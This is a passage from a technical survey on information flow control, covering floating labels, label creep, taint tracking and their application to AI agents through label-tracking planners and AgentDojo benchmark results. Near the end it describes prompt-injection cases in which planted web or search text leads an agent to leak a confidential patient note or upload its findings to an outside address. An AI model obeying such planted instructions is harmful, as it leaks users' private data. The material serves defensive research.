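BEEP's graph still contained the full path from the email to the back door. Across three staged attacks, BEEP's graphs were on average about 41 times smaller than those from the ordinary log, so most of the links in the ordinary log were spurious. The loss of information matters even though a log blocks nothing, because an investigator with 225 suspects has little information to narrow them down. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

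The method depends on finding every channel through which one unit can affect another. In an ordinary program, these channels are particular places in memory, which BEEP identifies from trial runs. An agent's context carries everything from one step to the next, so dividing its work at each tool call would not by itself separate the sources.

### Choosing the number of labels

Suppose a company has 40 confidential documents, ten from each of four departments, and an agent that can post to ten channels. The company could tag every document "secret", give each department its own tag, or give each document its own tag. Each channel has a rule for which tags it accepts, and a message passes if the channel accepts all its tags.

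| | Public or secret | One tag per department | One tag per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 2 | 16 | about 1.1 trillion |
| Most times a label can rise | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Bits in each label | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Yes-or-no decisions for ten channels | 10 | 40 | 400 |

The agent reads the finance department's budget and then its forecast, and tries to post a summary to the finance channel. With only two labels, the summary is secret from the first read. The finance channel cannot accept secret data, because accepting it would also admit the legal department's files, so the system blocks the post. With department tags, the label is {finance} after both reads and the post goes through. If the agent then reads a legal contract, the label rises to {finance, legal} and the finance channel rejects the agent's further posts.

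With document tags, the label rises at all three reads, but the finance channel makes the same decisions if it accepts all ten finance documents and no others. The extra tags matter only if some channel treats those documents differently, such as one for outside accountants who may see the budget but not the forecast. If every channel treats two documents alike, they can share a tag without changing which messages pass, so a company needs only as many tags as it has groups of documents that its rules treat differently.

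Shared tags make later changes harder. If the company publishes the budget, a summary tagged {finance} stays restricted, whereas one tagged only with the budget's own tag becomes public as soon as every channel accepts that tag.

Some rules apply to combinations of data. In Denning's example, the locations of combat units are more sensitive together than apart. Going from four tags to 40 raises the number of pairs to consider from 6 to 780, not counting larger groups. With more labels, a system also takes longer to find the least restrictive one that fits an output, and it needs more storage if it keeps several versions of one value under different labels.

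Finer tags don't help an agent that reads widely. If it opens one document from each department, its output can't be sent to any department's channel, whether the company uses 4 tags or 40. Adding tags delays the rise of the agent's label only while the agent reads from a few groups.

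## Floating labels: restricting a program by what it has read

A running program needs its own label so the system can decide what the program may read and where it may write. A *fixed label* is set before the program starts, and the system refuses any read that the label does not cover. With a *floating label*, the system allows the read, raises the program's label to cover it, and restricts where the program may write afterwards.

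Suppose a program has to add a line to a public log, read a secret file and write a secret report, in that order. If its label is fixed as public, the system blocks it from reading the file. If its label is fixed as secret, the system blocks the write to the log, because the program might put secrets there. With a floating label, all three steps succeed, because the label starts as public and becomes secret only when the program reads the file. But if the program reads the file first, it can no longer write to the log.

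Researchers at Stony Brook University point out that fixed integrity labels require someone to choose the right level in advance and make the system refuse some safe operations. A floating label removes the need to choose, but the program may be blocked halfway through its work because of what it has already read.

### The high-water mark in ADEPT-50

ADEPT-50 let people with different security clearances share one IBM computer. Weissman's 1969 paper, *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described how the system classified new files automatically. Each login session, or job, had a *clearance*, an upper limit on what it could open. The job's level was the lower of the user's and the terminal's, and its special-access compartments were those that both held. For example, if a user with a top secret clearance and seven compartments logged in at a secret terminal whose only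 compartment was not among those seven, the job had a secret clearance and no compartments.

ADEPT also kept a record of the most sensitive material that the job had opened so far. Each time the job opened a file, ADEPT updated this record:

level after = max(level before, level of the file)

compartments after = compartments before ∪ compartments of the file

The resulting label is the join of the labels of all the files opened. Weissman called it the *high-water mark*, after the bathtub ring that shows how high the water has been. ADEPT had four levels and up to 16 compartments, so the mark could rise at most 3 + 16 = 19 times in a job.

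A new file received the high-water mark of the job that created it. If an analyst opened a secret file and later wrote a notice about lunch in the same job, ADEPT classified the notice as secret. Weissman acknowledged that the scheme tended to overclassify files created late in a job, though it rarely underclassified files. The paper gives no count of overclassified files. A user could lower the job's clearance with a command, but not below the high-water mark. To get a lower mark, the user had to start a new job.

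The high-water mark determined the classification of new files but did not restrict writes to existing ones. Weissman's rules for opening an existing file compare the file with the job's clearance, not the job's high-water mark, so a job could read a secret file and copy the text into an existing unclassified one. Later systems prevented this by checking the floating label at every write. As a result, an overclassified program in these systems can't write to anything with a less restrictive label, whereas in ADEPT it only produced overclassified files.

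### The low-water mark and self-revocation

Biba's version for integrity ranks trusted data at the top, so a program's label drops when the program reads less trusted data. This label is called a *low-water mark*. Here the order is reversed, with untrusted data at the top, so the program's label rises as before. *LOMAC*, a security module from NAI Labs for free Unix systems, implemented Biba's model.

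*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes the Linux version, which has two labels. System programs and their settings are trusted, while the network, downloads and ordinary users' files are untrusted. Files keep their labels. A process starts with the label of the process that created it and becomes untrusted as soon as it reads an untrusted file or receives data from the network. After that, it cannot change trusted files or send signals to trusted processes, even with administrator privileges, and it never becomes trusted again.

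This rule sorts programs into trusted and untrusted without a list of users or network services. When an ordinary user logs in, the login program is trusted, but the user's command shell becomes untrusted when it reads a settings file from the user's own directory. Every program the user starts from that shell is also untrusted.

Some system programs cannot work under this rule because their job is to carry untrusted data into trusted places. Fraser exempted several of them:

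- pump, which takes network settings from a remote server and writes them to a trusted file
- syslogd, which copies messages from untrusted programs into the trusted system log
- sshd, through which administrators log in remotely
- lup, which copies downloaded updates into the trusted area, ideally after an administrator has checked them

Each exemption amounts to a standing endorsement. If an attacker takes over an exempt program while it is trusted, LOMAC does not stop the program from damaging trusted files.

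LOMAC treated all files in the shared temporary directory as untrusted, so programs that depend on temporary files, such as the compiler gcc, could not run as trusted. An earlier version with three levels protected more files but made people run separate text editors for files at different levels. Fraser left the three-level scheme out of the 2001 version. As evidence that people could tolerate LOMAC, Fraser reports that the chief scientist of NAI Labs used a workstation for 11 days without noticing that LOMAC was running. This evidence is weak because it concerns one person who used the machine only lightly, and because ordinary work is untrusted from the moment of login and so has little access left to lose.

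*Self-revocation* occurs when a program's read takes away access it was already using. Suppose a trusted program opens a system settings file, writes half of it, reads a web page and then tries to write the rest. LOMAC checks every write, so the second half fails even though the file is still open. The Stony Brook researchers point out that applications are not written to handle such failures. The half-written file may also do more harm than a refusal at the start would have.

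Revoking access is also technically difficult, because a program can map a file into its memory and then change the file without making a request that LOMAC could check. Fraser suggested revoking or restricting these mappings when a program becomes untrusted. The manual page for the FreeBSD version, *mac lomac.4*, lists settings for this. It also describes auxiliary labels, which let a program start with less trust and regain it later.

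The Stony Brook researchers describe a variant of the low-water mark called Self-Revocation Free Downgrading. One simple way to prevent self-revocation is to refuse untrusted reads while the program has a trusted file open for writing. This fixes the program's label until it closes the file, so the system avoids the failed write but brings back the refused read.

### LIO: a floating label inside one program

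ADEPT and LOMAC label whole sessions or processes, while LIO, a library for the programming language Haskell, applies the same idea to parts of a single program. Its developers, Stefan and colleagues, trace the floating label from ADEPT-50 through the research operating systems Asbestos, HiStar and Flume. Krohn and Tromer argue that Asbestos is inherently open to certain high-capacity hidden channels, and prove that Flume does not have them.

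LIO gives each computation a *current label*, L, which covers all the data the computation can see. It also lets a program hold sealed values, each with its own label. The program can store a sealed value, pass it on or inspect its label without seeing the contents. To see the contents, it has to call *unlabel*, which raises the current label. The clearance, C, is the upper limit on the current label.

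| Operation | Condition | Effect on the current label |
|---|---|---|
| unlabel a value labelled a | L ⊔ a ⊑ C | rises to L ⊔ a |
| seal a value with label a | L ⊑ a ⊑ C | none |
| write to a place labelled s | L ⊑ s ⊑ C | none |
| run a subcomputation with toLabeled and bound b | L ⊑ b ⊑ C, and the subcomputation's final label ⊑ b | returns to L afterwards |

A computation can lower its clearance but not raise it. If its clearance equals the label of the user it serves, it cannot open other users' data and so cannot leak that data through hidden channels. The clearance also limits writes, because otherwise malicious code could copy a file it may not yet read and open the copy after permissions change. When the current label reaches the clearance, the program can read nothing more restrictive, so its label is effectively fixed.

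The clearance and the bound b also protect against deliberate creep. An untrusted library could return a value with a label so restrictive that opening the value makes the calling program useless. Stefan and colleagues call this a *poison pill*. If the caller sets a bound, a library that exceeds it spoils only its own result.

### A program with and without toLabeled

Stefan and colleagues illustrate toLabeled with a conference website on which an author changes part of a submitted paper, such as its abstract. In the simplified version below, the stored paper is secret, the program starts as public, and the last line writes to a public log:

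```
old    := unlabel(stored)
merged := merge(change, old)
sealed := label(secret, merged)
save(sealed)
log("update finished")
```

The program fails at the last line, although the message contains nothing from the paper. With toLabeled, the first three lines become a separate block:

```
sealed := toLabeled(secret):
    old := unlabel(stored)
    return merge(change, old)
save(sealed)
log("update finished")
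```

| Step | Current label without toLabeled | Current label with toLabeled |
|---|---|---|
| start | public | public |
| open the stored paper | secret | secret, inside the block |
| merge the change | secret | secret, inside the block |
| seal the merged paper | secret | public again, after the block |
| save the paper | secret, allowed | public, allowed |
| write to the log | secret, blocked | public, allowed |

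The save succeeds in both versions because the paper's place in the database is secret, and both public and secret computations may write there. In the second version, the main program passes the merged paper to the database as a sealed value, without ever reading it.

toLabeled has to return the merged paper sealed because the main program's label is public again. If it returned the paper as ordinary data, the next line of the program could print it in the public log.

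Errors need the same protection. Suppose a public variable starts as true, a block raises an error only if a secret is true, and the line after the block sets the variable to false. If the error could escape from the block, the program would skip that line exactly when the secret is true, and the variable would end up equal to the secret. LIO therefore keeps the error inside the sealed result until the program opens it. However, a program may save a sealed result without opening it. It may then store an error in place of the paper, and nobody will notice until someone next reads the paper.

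### Leaks through termination and timing

Stefan and colleagues prove noninterference for LIO, but only for runs that finish. The message "update finished" has the same text whatever the paper contains, but it appears only if the merge finishes. Because the merge has read the paper, whether the message appears can reveal something about the paper's contents.

*Addressing Covert Termination and Timing Channels in Concurrent Information Flow Systems* (Stefan, Russo, Buiras and colleagues, 2012) turns this into an attack. A program guesses each possible value of a secret number in order. For each guess, a toLabeled block reads the secret and runs forever if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the block ends and the program publicly prints that the secret is not that number. If the secret is 4, the program rules out 0, 1, 2 and 3 and then prints nothing more.

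Guessing values one at a time is slow because a 16-bit secret has 65,536 possible values. A program that can run several threads at once needs only one thread for each bit. Each of the 16 threads gets stuck at a point that reveals its bit, so the attack time grows with the number of bits rather than the number of possible values.

Threads can also leak a secret through timing, even without a clock. In the paper's example, one thread waits five seconds inside a toLabeled block if the secret is true, and prints "True" after the block whether or not it waited. The other thread always waits one second and prints "False". "False" therefore normally comes first if the secret is true and second if it is false, so the second word usually reveals the secret.

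The concurrent version of LIO replaced toLabeled with two operations. The first, forkLIO, starts the sensitive computation in a new thread with its own floating label and immediately returns a handle for the result. The second, waitLIO, raises the caller's label to that of the result before the caller starts waiting. A program that has learned whether the sensitive thread finished can therefore no longer write to public places. In the paper-update example, the new thread itself would have to save the paper, and the public log could include "update started" but not "update finished".

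An outsider can still learn something by timing responses. Releasing outputs on a schedule, such as one every millisecond, reduces this leak. If the program misses its slot, the interval doubles to two milliseconds, and the outsider learns only that the schedule changed. *Securing functional programs with floating-label information-flow control* (Buiras, 2016) describes later attacks on concurrent LIO that use the processor's cache and Haskell's reuse of results it has already computed. Separate threads therefore do not completely isolate computations if the threads share hardware or stored results.

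### Leaks through changing labels

A label can also reveal a secret if the secret determines how far the label rises. An early form of toLabeled took no bound and gave the result the block's final label. Suppose a block opens a secret yes-or-no value and reads something top secret only if the value is yes. The result's label is top secret for yes and secret for no, whatever the block returns. If public code may inspect that label, it can learn the value without opening anything.

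The early version of LIO closed this leak by raising the current label whenever a program inspected a label, as if the program had opened the value. The later version instead requires the program to declare the bound b in advance, so the label is the same in every run. Stefan and colleagues chose the later design because their applications often had to inspect labels. For example, before opening any papers, the conference site uses their labels to select the ones a user may see. However, the programmer has to predict how restrictive the result will be, which floating labels were supposed to make unnecessary. Stefan and colleagues note that their experience comes mostly from web applications.

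Stored data raise the same problem. Suppose a web application keeps a public log and has to record an error message that contains a user's private data. If the log's label is fixed, the system refuses the entry. Raising the label would allow the entry but can leak a secret, as in Fenton's program, where a variable's label rises in only one branch. In LIO the attack is even simpler, because a program can inspect the variable's label directly.

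Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, solve this by giving each variable two labels. The first protects the variable's contents, and the second, called the *label on the label*, protects the information in the first. A computation may change the first label only if the computation's current label is no more restrictive than the second. If anyone may inspect a variable's label, a computation that has read a secret can no longer change that label.

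The program therefore has to use an operation called *upgrade* to raise the variable's label before it opens the secret. The label then rises in every run, whatever the secret is, so it reveals nothing about the secret.

Programmers may forget to do this, so the system also offers automatic upgrades. Just before the current label rises, it upgrades every such variable that the computation would otherwise lose the right to change. This avoids self-revocation, because the variables' labels rise together with the program's. But it also spreads label creep. If a program uses a log, a visitor counter and a list of page titles, reading one secret makes all three secret, even if the program then changes only the log. To limit this, the programmer can use a block that names the variables to upgrade. Inside the block, the program cannot write to any others.

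### Where the restriction goes

A floating label does not prevent label creep on its own, because the system still propagates labels conservatively from everything a program reads. The program can write public output until it first reads a secret, which is its only advantage over a program whose label is fixed at secret from the start. Unlike a program fixed at public, it can read secrets, but doing so may prevent it from finishing a task that it could have completed without them.

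LIO's blocks and threads remove some creep by moving the restriction from the program to a sealed result. This works when the rest of the program only has to store the result or pass it on, as in the paper update. Buiras writes that programmers often open too many values in one place by mistake and then cannot produce any useful output. The thesis also cites the developers of GitStar, a web application built on LIO, who did not feel overly constrained. Their experience suggests that programmers can learn to divide their code this way, but the thesis does not report how many operations LIO blocked or how much code they had to restructure.

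Sealing does not help when the next step depends on the result. Suppose a program uses a block to check whether a confidential contract has expired, and should post a public reminder if it has. The program must open the sealed answer to decide whether to post, but opening it raises the program's label, and the system then refuses the post. The label is warranted because the reminder would reveal a fact from the contract, so the program can post it only if someone with authority over the contract allows the release. An AI agent is in the same position when its planner has to read one tool's result to choose the next call.

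## Labels on smaller units of data

The label on the reminder about the expired contract is warranted, but many other refusals happen only because one label covers too much data. A system's *granularity* is the size of the unit that carries one label. The unit can be as large as a whole session or process, as in ADEPT and LOMAC, or as small as a variable, a record field or a single byte. LIO is a mixed design that labels both computations and sealed values.

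### One program at three granularities

Suppose a program reads a public notice and an employee record in which the name is public and the salary is secret. It then prints to a public screen:

```
notice := read("notice")
staff  := read("staff record")
print(notice)
print(staff.name)
print(staff.salary)
```

| Output | One label per process | One label per variable | One label per field |
|---|---|---|---|
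| notice | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| staff.name | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| staff.salary | blocked | blocked | blocked |

With one label for the process, reading the record makes the whole process secret, so the system blocks all three outputs. With variable labels, the notice stays public, but the record has a single label, the join of public and secret, so the name is as restricted as the salary. With field labels, the system blocks only the salary, which is all the policy requires. The same choice arises when an AI agent's software labels a tool result, since an email's sender and text could have separate labels.

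Rajani and Garg (2018), in *Types for Information Flow Control*, distinguish the granularity of labelling from the granularity of the labels themselves. Replacing "secret" with 40 document tags would not help this program if the whole process had only one label, because reading the record would still put the record's tag on everything the process prints.

### Translating between fine and coarse systems

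Coarse-grained systems need not reject more safe programs than fine-grained ones, though researchers long assumed they must. Rajani and Garg proved this for systems that check a program before it runs. They took one language that labels every value, including nested values, and another that gives each computation a single label, and showed how to translate any program that either language accepts into one that the other accepts and that does the same thing. Vassena, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back*, extend their 2019 proof of the same result for labels that the system computes at run time.

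Translating from fine-grained to coarse-grained tracking requires an operation like LIO's toLabeled, which confines a read's effect on the program's label to one block. In the example above, the record would hold two sealed fields. The program could open the name while its own label stayed public. To calculate a pay rise, it would open the salary inside a block and get back a sealed result.

The equivalence concerns what programmers can express, but the programs they actually write can still suffer from label creep. A program that opens the salary in its main body can no longer write to the public screen, even if a better arrangement of the code exists. Vassena and colleagues describe their translation as a naive algorithm for finding such an arrangement, but its input must be a program written for a fine-grained system.

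Moving a coarse-grained program to a fine-grained system does not eliminate creep either. Vassena and colleagues add an operation called *taint* to the fine-grained language, which reduces precision so that the translated program's label rises with the original's. The translated program therefore has the same restrictions as before.

Both translations also rely on the program having separate steps, which a single call to a language model does not have.

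### Array indices and pointers

Even fine labels can spread to data that has little to do with the source. This error is called *over-tainting*, and the extra labels are spurious. The opposite error is *under-tainting*, in which data that depends on the source lacks the label, so a leak can go unnoticed. Hough and Bell (2021), in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, point out that what counts as over-tainting depends on the purpose of the tracking. The amount of information passed on is a poor test of over-tainting. For example, the statement y := x mod 2 passes on only one bit of x, but users generally expect a tracker to report it.

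If a program reads table[i] and i is secret, the element can reveal i even if the whole table is public. For example, a keyboard driver may use the number of the pressed key to look up a character. If a tracker ignores the index's label, the character loses that label, and the tracker misses a spy program that copies what the user types. Passing the index's label on to the element lets the tracker detect the spy program, but it also labels elements that reveal nothing, as when every entry in the table is the same.

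A pointer is in effect an index into all of memory. *Pointer tainting* passes a pointer's label to any data the program reads through it. If that data includes more pointers, the label can spread from one data structure to the next.

In *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless*, Slowinska and Bos (2010) stood by their earlier criticism of pointer tainting. According to the rebuttal *Tainting is not pointless* (2010), they had argued that false alarms and missed attacks were serious and inherent. The rebuttal says that many of their arguments apply only to malware analysis, not to protection against memory corruption such as buffer overflows. This defence is of limited help for confidentiality labels, because tracking where private data goes in a machine is closer to malware analysis.

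### Branches on labelled data

In *Implicit Flows* (2008), King, Hicks and colleagues measured how many false alarms come from tracking branches. They used JLift, a tool that checks Java programs without running them, on three methods of logging in to a server and three cryptographic routines. They labelled data such as passwords and keys as secret and the output channels as public, then checked by hand whether each path that JLift reported could occur.

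JLift raised 887 alarms, of which 725 were false. All the false alarms concerned implicit flows, and most came from errors that could never happen. Almost any line of Java can fail, for example by using an object that does not exist or reading past the end of an array. If the line runs only after a test on a secret, a failure would reveal the result of the test, so JLift has to raise an alarm unless it can rule the failure out. Five kinds of run-time error accounted for 757 alarms, of which 706 were false. In the DES encryption routine, JLift flagged nearly every line of the code that prepares the key. Ordinary branches caused 46 alarms, of which 14 were false.

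Ignoring branches would have been worse for security. Of the 162 real leaks, 145 were implicit. All 67 real leaks in the login code were implicit, so a tool that looked only for explicit flows would have missed them. However, King and colleagues counted every violation of noninterference as a real leak and did not rate how severe each one was. Several of the login leaks revealed that a username was valid, but only after the server had accepted the password.

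A small leak matters more if an attacker can repeat it. King and colleagues give the example of a function that reports whether a secret number is greater than a number the attacker chooses. Each call reveals at most one bit, but an attacker who halves the range of possible values each time can find a 32-bit secret in 32 calls.

*Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code* (2009) distinguishes malicious programs, which are written to leak data, from nonmalicious ones. A malicious program can copy an entire secret through branches, one bit at a time. Nonmalicious programs also copy data through branches when they convert text. To make the character < safe for a web page, for example, a program may test for it and then output the fixed string "&amp;lt;" without copying the original character.

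Hough and Bell compared tracking methods on 48 text conversions of this kind. They gave each input character its own label and knew in advance which labels the output should have. In all five programs that prepare text for web pages, a tracker that ignored branches found none of the 36 correct labels, while one that followed every branch found all 36 but added 252 false ones. The input had 8 characters and the output had 36, so there were 8 × 36 = 288 possible pairs. The second tracker reported all of them, giving every output character the label of every input character, which is label explosion within a single short conversion.

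Following every branch produced false labels in 45 of the 48 tests. When Hough and Bell lengthened the inputs from 8 units to 1,024, this method's accuracy score fell to zero, also in 45 tests. They also describe two debugging tools with the same problem. One identified almost all of a program's configuration settings as causes of an error, and the other marked almost all of a program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant to a failure.

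A tracker can instead follow only the branches that reveal a lot about the input. According to Hough and Bell, *DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) did this by looking for paths that only one input value can reach. If a program takes the path for a plus sign, the input must have been a plus sign, but many values can pass a test for "greater than 2,000". Hough and Bell tested a related method that follows only tests for equality. It missed 132 correct labels, 102 of them in conversions that typically test whether a character falls within a range or belongs to a set.

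Even after choosing the right branches, a system must determine how long their labels should stay in force. Hough and Bell give the example of a routine that changes each plus sign to a space and stops with an error if the input already contains a space. Because of the possible error, the paths through the routine rejoin only at its end, and the standard rule keeps a branch's label in force until that point. When the routine converts "Hello+World", the label of the plus sign therefore spreads to all five letters of "World".

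Hough and Bell's method, Conflux, ends the effect of a branch sooner. It produced false labels in only 2 of the 48 tests and had the best score, or tied for best, in 43. However, it missed all 36 correct labels in one of the five web-page conversions. It is better suited to debugging than to stopping an attacker, because Hough and Bell did not design it for programs that try to evade tracking.

### Shared objects

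Labels on fields can also spread when several parts of a program refer to the same object. FlowDroid, a tool that checks Android apps for leaks without running them, follows labelled data through chains of fields, such as the cover image of a screen's data loader. These chains can be arbitrarily long, so FlowDroid limits them to a fixed length.

*Field-Sensitive Over-Tainting Reduction in IFDS Taint Analysis via CFL-Reachability* (Gui, Tao and Xue, 2026) shows the effect in a music app. The app stores sensitive data in one field of an object and logs a different field of the same object. If FlowDroid keeps only two fields of each chain, it drops the last one, treats the entire object as sensitive and reports a leak that cannot happen. Keeping three fields prevents this false alarm, but a longer chain could cause another.

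No tool can follow both fields and procedure calls exactly in every program, because that problem is undecidable. Gui and colleagues' tool, TnFix, works out which chains of fields can occur and discards the others. On 29 apps, it reduced false alarms by 12.2% on average.

Smaller units can still combine unrelated data. If a program packs eight yes-or-no answers into one byte, a byte-level label covers all eight. Hough and Bell list caches and this kind of packing among the causes of over-tainting that Conflux does not address.

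### A separate execution state for each user

Servers share state between users. Suppose Alice asks a web server for her private page, and then Bob asks for his. If the server has one label for the whole process, it can send data only to Alice after the first request and to nobody after the second. Starting a full process for every user would avoid this but would take more memory.

The research system Asbestos has a lighter alternative called *event processes*, which give one server program a separate execution state for each user. Each state has its own label and its own copy of any memory it changes. The state serving Alice keeps the label {Alice} and the state serving Bob keeps {Bob}, although both run the same code. Vassena and colleagues mention event processes among several features that compensate for the imprecision of labelling whole processes.

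Event processes work well if most requests each concern only one user. But if Alice asks for an hour when both she and Bob are free, one event process has to read both calendars, and its list of permitted readers becomes empty. That label is warranted, so dividing the server further would not help.

### Faceted values

*Secure multi-execution* also separates data, by running a program once with the secrets and once without them. The run with the secrets may write only to private channels, while the other may write to public ones. In *Typed Faceted Values for Secure Information Flow in Haskell*, Austin, Knowles and Flanagan simulate this in a single run with *faceted values*, which each have a private and a public version.

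The expression ⟨bank ? 4321 : 0000⟩ represents a bank customer's PIN. An observer with the bank's permission sees 4321, and everyone else sees 0000. If the program tests whether the PIN is greater than 2,000, the result is ⟨bank ? true : false⟩, so each observer gets an answer that fits the PIN they see.

Faceted values also offer a way to handle Fenton's program, which leaks the secret a into b. Austin and colleagues compare four ways to handle an assignment that depends on a secret, such as the one to c. In the version of the program given earlier, the results are:

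| What the system does at the assignment to c | Public view of b if a is true | Public view of b if a is false | Authorised view of b if a is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| raises c's label | true | false | false |
| stops the program | true | no result | no result |
| skips the assignment | true | true | true |
| keeps two versions of c | true | true | false |

The correct value in the last column is `false`. Raising `c`'s label gives authorised users the correct answer but reveals `a` to everyone. Stopping execution can also block programs that would not have leaked anything, and the public may notice that the program stopped. Skipping the assignment protects `a` but gives authorised users a wrong answer. Only faceted values both hide `a` from the public and give authorised users the correct answer.

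They can also avoid spurious labels that a join would attach. In Denning's example y := k × x, if k is 0 then both versions of y are 0, so the public version is correct. But if an output depends on the secret, the public version is computed from a stand-in such as 0000. The program can still send it, and the recipient may not realise that it is wrong, whereas a blocked message would show that something is missing.

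Adding the faceted values ⟨A ? 3 : 0⟩ and ⟨B ? 4 : 0⟩ produces a result with four versions: 7 for someone with both permissions, 3 for someone with only A's, 4 for someone with only B's, and 0 for someone with neither. A value that depends on n independent labels can have 2ⁿ versions, so ten labels can lead to 1,024. A bit vector needs only ten bits to record the same ten labels, but with faceted values the program may have to repeat a calculation for every version.

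### Annotation and running time

Fine-grained systems usually require more annotations because programmers have to label individual values. In a coarse-grained system, Vassena and colleagues note, one label is often enough to protect everything a thread handles. Programmers then have to divide the program into compartments to avoid creep. Fine-grained systems are often easier to apply to existing programs because they need annotations but not restructuring. However, they are harder to prove secure. In Vassena and colleagues' work, the security proofs for the fine-grained languages were 43% to 74% longer than those for the coarse-grained ones.

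Programmers also have to work around false alarms. King and colleagues examined Civitas, a voting system with over 13,000 lines of code in Jif, a version of Java that checks labels before a program runs. They found 568 empty error handlers, about one for every 23 lines. These handlers do nothing when an error occurs and exist mainly to satisfy the checker. In 429 of them, the programmers named the error "imposs", for impossible. If one of these errors did occur, the program would continue without reporting it.

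Tracking small units at run time also slows programs down. *Program-object Level Data Flow Analysis with Applications* notes that byte-level tracking avoids the dependency explosion of process-level logs but adds a lot of running time. Bosman, Slowinska and Bos report in *Minemu* that such trackers typically make programs about ten times slower. Their own tracker, built for speed, still makes real applications take 1.5 to 3 times as long.

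Checking a program before it runs avoids this slowdown, but the check can take a long time. Gui and colleagues gave FlowDroid three hours and 256 GB of memory for each of 36 Android apps, and it failed to finish 7. TnFix completed all 7 and was on average 2.5 times as fast on the other 29, because it spent less time following chains of fields that could not occur.

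## Why agents that read many sources are hit hardest

A checker for Java or Android code can follow individual fields and variables because the program specifies where each value goes. The software that runs an AI agent has access only to the text that enters and leaves the language model. Without further assumptions about the model, it has to give the whole context a single label, and the context grows with everything the agent reads.

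### The agent loop with labels

Costa and colleagues call the simplest agent of this kind the basic planner. It keeps the conversation history and a single label for all of it. In outline, the loop with label tracking is:

```
history := the user's request
label   := trusted, public
repeat
    reply := model(history)
    if reply is a final answer then return it
    if the policy forbids the tool call under label then stop
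    result := run the tool call
    add reply and result to history
    label := label ⊔ (label of result)
```

The model's reply, the tool it chooses and every argument of the call get the label of the whole history. The software compares this label with the tool's policy before running the tool. The result gets the join of the call's label and the labels of all stored data that the tool read. If the tool changes stored data, that data gets the same label.

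Once the agent's history is labeled untrusted, even a trusted source can no longer supply trusted data. If the agent looks up a supplier in the company's own register, the answer is labeled untrusted because the request was untrusted.

### One email from outside

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to tell a colleague, Dana, what a supplier's latest email says, to book the meeting it proposes and to pay the attached invoice. The assistant first checks the calendar, which the user shares with Dana, and then opens the email, which only the user and the supplier may read.

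| Added to the history | Its own label | Label of the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| the user's request | trusted, everyone | trusted, everyone |
| the calendar | trusted, {user, Dana} | trusted, {user, Dana} |
| the supplier's email | untrusted, {user, supplier} | untrusted, {user} |

The software now blocks booking and paying, because both require a trusted context. It also blocks the message to Dana, because the context is untrusted and Dana is not a permitted reader. The assistant can't even send Dana the calendar, although Dana is allowed to open it and the assistant could have sent it one step earlier. The assistant can still read more and answer the user, since Costa and colleagues treat both as harmless. The user gets a summary and has to do the rest by hand.

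The email in this example is genuine. Costa and colleagues give a similar case, in which an agent checks three emails for a meeting request and books the meeting if it finds one. The agent violates the policy only if it finds a request and tries to book the meeting. They call this a fundamental limitation of the basic planner, and their FIDES system reduces it by keeping data like these emails out of the history.

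### What the restriction costs

The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) states that conservative propagation may make agents unusable unless someone devises safe, automated rules for declassification. Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated work environments, to measure the effect. They ran the basic planner with GPT-4o, without attacks, and compared the share of tasks it completed with and without policy checks.

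| Environment | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| office work | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% |
| travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |

Travel did not suffer, because many of its tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks, and none did. The damage therefore depends on what the tools require as well as on what the agent reads. It also depends on how the data is labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. One attack through an email body was enough to make every email body untrusted, including those from coworkers. A company that trusted its internal mail would probably see fewer refusals.

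A fairer comparison may be with agents that ask a person before every consequential action, as many commercial agents do. Kolluri and colleagues found that, with o3-mini, such an agent needed 48.2 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed. The basic planner with labels completed as many tasks with 32.4 approvals, and it finished 35.5% of all tasks without asking anyone.

The advantage disappeared on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Every tool call by the agent with labels needed approval, because pages on such sites contain strangers' posts that make the context untrusted almost at once, and because even a click counts as an action with consequences.

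### How agents differ from ordinary programs

A model can pass on the information in a text without recognisably copying its wording. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a research agent that reads a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note in an analyst's style and include it in its report. The report reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment without repeating the note's wording, so a tracker that looks for copied text would miss the leak.

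An input can also determine which tool the agent calls. In another example from Cai and colleagues, a search result claims that the agent must submit all its findings to an outside address before it runs any code, and the agent calls an upload tool instead of its usual one. A conventional program would make this choice in a visible branch, but the model makes it somewhere in its weights. Here the attacker's address reappears in the upload call, but an instruction to delete a file rather than archive it might leave no such trace.

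The software can't conclude from an output that the model ignored a particular input. Researchers have begun to estimate which inputs mattered, but the basic planner doesn't attempt this and joins all the labels.

Agents also lack a programmer who arranges the reads in advance. A programmer writing a web application in LIO knows the sequence of steps, so they can put a secret read in a separate block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts a phone app, which a developer builds for a fixed set of tasks, with an agent, which receives its task in everyday language and works out the details as it goes. The model chooses what to read, often without information about what the policy will forbid afterwards. In one Slack task, Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o requested a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and this unnecessary read made the context untrusted.

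Finally, an agent uses one context for many steps. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email that lists ten tasks, each needing a tool that requires a trusted context. Once the agent has read the email, all ten calls fail the check, and a person would have to approve each one. The basic planner handles all ten tasks in the same history, whereas a server can handle ten requests in separate processes.

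### How soon a context becomes untrusted

Suppose that a share p of the documents an agent might read is untrusted and that each read is an independent draw. The context is still trusted after n reads only if all n documents were trusted, which has probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, this is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 after 20 reads and 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08 after 50.

| Share of untrusted documents | Still trusted after 5 reads | After 20 reads | After 50 reads |
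|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 |

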